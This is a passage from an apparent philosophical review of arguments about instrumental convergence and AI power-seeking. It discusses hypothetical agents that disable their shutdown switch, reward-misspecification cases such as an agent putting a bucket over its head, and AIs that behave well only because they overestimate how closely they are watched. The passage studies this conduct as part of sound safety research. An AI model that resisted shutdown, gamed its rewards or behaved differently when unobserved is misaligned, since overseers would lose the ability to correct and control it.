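He accepts the first premise and asks what "promotes" means in the second. One natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but this needs a baseline for comparison. The baseline can't be doing nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it as long as he leaves the university alone. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more probable than doing nothing does.

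Sharadin concludes that anyone who explains promoting a goal in terms of probability should compare an act with a specific alternative. Suppose Artie will get the job if he writes to the head of department or the dean, but not if he writes to the president. Writing to the head then promotes his goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean.

On this view, the claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until we specify the alternative. Sharadin argues that neither this account of promotion nor a rival account based on fit supports Bostrom's conclusion. The alternative matters in Gallow's example of an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources might eventually get you the milk, which is better than doing nothing but worse than going straight to the shop.

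One reply is that any agent choosing between options makes such comparisons. The coin guesser compares disabling its switch with leaving it alone, and finds disabling it better. The milk example suggests that brief, easily completed goals are safer, but it doesn't show what happens with open-ended ones. The probability of success is also too crude a measure for a goal like making as many paperclips as possible, because the agent cares about the expected number.

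An agent with a wrong model may do something it has no instrumental reason to do. Sharadin says that if his umbrella is full of holes, he has no instrumental reason to put it up. But someone who hasn't noticed the holes will put it up anyway. So even if acquiring resources would not promote an AI's goal, the AI might still try to acquire them.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

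1. Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The prediction of catastrophe depends on the third claim, which doesn't follow from the first two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an AI would disempower humanity only if it had very little objection to doing so or cared enormously about something else.

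One reason to fear this is that people train AIs on rewards that don't match what they want. Researchers call this reward misspecification. It differs from model misspecification because it concerns the goal the AI learns, not its beliefs. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants and put a bucket over its head. A learned goal may also fail in new settings. An agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

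Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that language models understand much more about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this shows only that the model knew the right answer. A better test would let a model act and give it something to gain from causing harm.

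He also criticizes the argument that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because being off is a single permanent state. Suppose engineers replace that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave, each a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour entering it as favour staying out. Thorstad argues that either engineers can remove the danger by offering AIs Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, in which case counting states is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

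The second alternative seems right, and it is a good reason not to rely on counting alone. But it doesn't help when we know something about the goal. A coin guesser that earns no points in Dreamland would avoid Dreamland no matter how many states it had.

Thorstad is right that the third claim needs its own argument. That argument has to be about goals, because Thorstad has competing concerns that hold him back, and an agent with a single open-ended goal has none. Even if the third claim is false, what the second claim describes could still cause serious harm, because an agent can do that without permanently disempowering humanity.

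### From scattered errors to unsystematic goals

Hägele and colleagues' finding that language models' errors were more scattered when they reasoned for longer might suggest another argument:

1. The longer advanced AIs work on a task, the larger the share of their errors that is random.
2. An agent whose errors are mostly random does not push consistently towards a wrong goal.
3. Dangerous goal pursuit requires a consistent push.
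4. So advanced AIs are less likely to pursue a dangerous goal.

The second premise is unreliable because the measured errors may concern the means rather than the end. A burglar who tries a different window every night is unpredictable in his choice of window, but he always wants to get into the house, so his preferences can be consistent.

Random errors also don't always cancel out. If an AI has a 5% chance of irreversibly disabling a safeguard each time it runs, the chance that it does so within 100 independent runs is over 99%. Averaging many answers to an exam question reduces random error, but later runs that leave the safeguard alone don't restore it.

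The argument works better for long plans in which every step has to succeed. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right with probability 0.9, it completes the plan about 0.5% of the time. But if it can notice a failed step and retry it once, its chance of getting each step right rises to 0.99, and its chance of completing the plan rises to about 61%. Scattered errors therefore reduce the danger most when an agent can't detect and correct them.

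### How a wrong model can increase the danger

An AI with exactly the goals its overseers want can still be dangerous if its model is wrong. Suppose a machine and its overseers both value a finished job at 1 point and an accident at minus 100. The true chance of an accident is 5% per job, so each job loses 4 points on average. But the machine considers only hypotheses in which the chance is 0.5% or less, so it expects to gain at least half a point per job.

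The machine keeps working, however many accidents it causes. Its best-fitting hypothesis is always that the accident risk is 0.5%, and it attributes any accidents beyond that rate to chance. Its overseers can't persuade it that the risk is higher, because none of its hypotheses includes a higher risk.

If the machine discounts by 0.9 a round and faces a 0.1 chance of shutdown, it will give up at least 2.37 points to disable its switch, like the coin guesser. Disabling the switch would leave both the machine and its overseers about 19 points worse off. A machine with the same goal and the right model would prefer that they turn it off. The danger comes entirely from the false belief, and the machine's preferences are consistent throughout.

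False beliefs can also defeat deterrence. A well-informed agent might behave because it expects people to catch it. But an agent that badly underestimates that risk, like the overconfident agent in Xu and colleagues' deception game, may misbehave anyway and cause harm, even though its attempt never had a chance of succeeding.

Some wrong models make an agent safer, but developers can't count on such errors to last. An AI might behave well only because it overestimates how closely people are watching it. Its developers will want the next version to understand the world better, and a version without this mistake could stop behaving well.

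### Verdicts

| Argument for lower risk | Does it depend on confusing a wrong model with incoherence? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AIs have wrong models, so they are incoherent and lack convergent subgoals | Yes | Nothing as it stands. If it starts from limited computation instead, it shows that some theorems don't apply. |
| Chaos and randomness limit prediction (Heninger and Johnson, The Conversation) | No | Limits on long plans that an agent can't adjust |
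| We can't predict an advanced AI's acts, so we can't predict its subgoals | No | Doubt about particular acts, and about subgoals if we don't know the AI's goals and beliefs |
| Agents can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable (EJT) | No | Advanced AIs may not maximize expected utility, but they may still want to stay on |
| Avoiding exploitation doesn't force AIs to maximize expected utility (Bales) | No | We have to study what AIs want and believe, because the axioms alone predict nothing |
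| Random desires favour few particular means (Gallow) | No | Only weak tendencies for arbitrary desires, though goals that reward more success may behave differently |
| Accounts of promotion don't support Bostrom's conclusion (Sharadin) | No | We have to compare acquiring resources with specific alternatives |
| Finding power useful doesn't imply seeking it catastrophically (Thorstad) | No | Predictions of catastrophe need a separate argument about AIs' goals |
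| Errors become more random, so goal pursuit becomes less systematic | No, but it makes a similar mistake by treating scattered errors as unstable goals | Lower risk from long plans in which the agent can't correct its mistakes |
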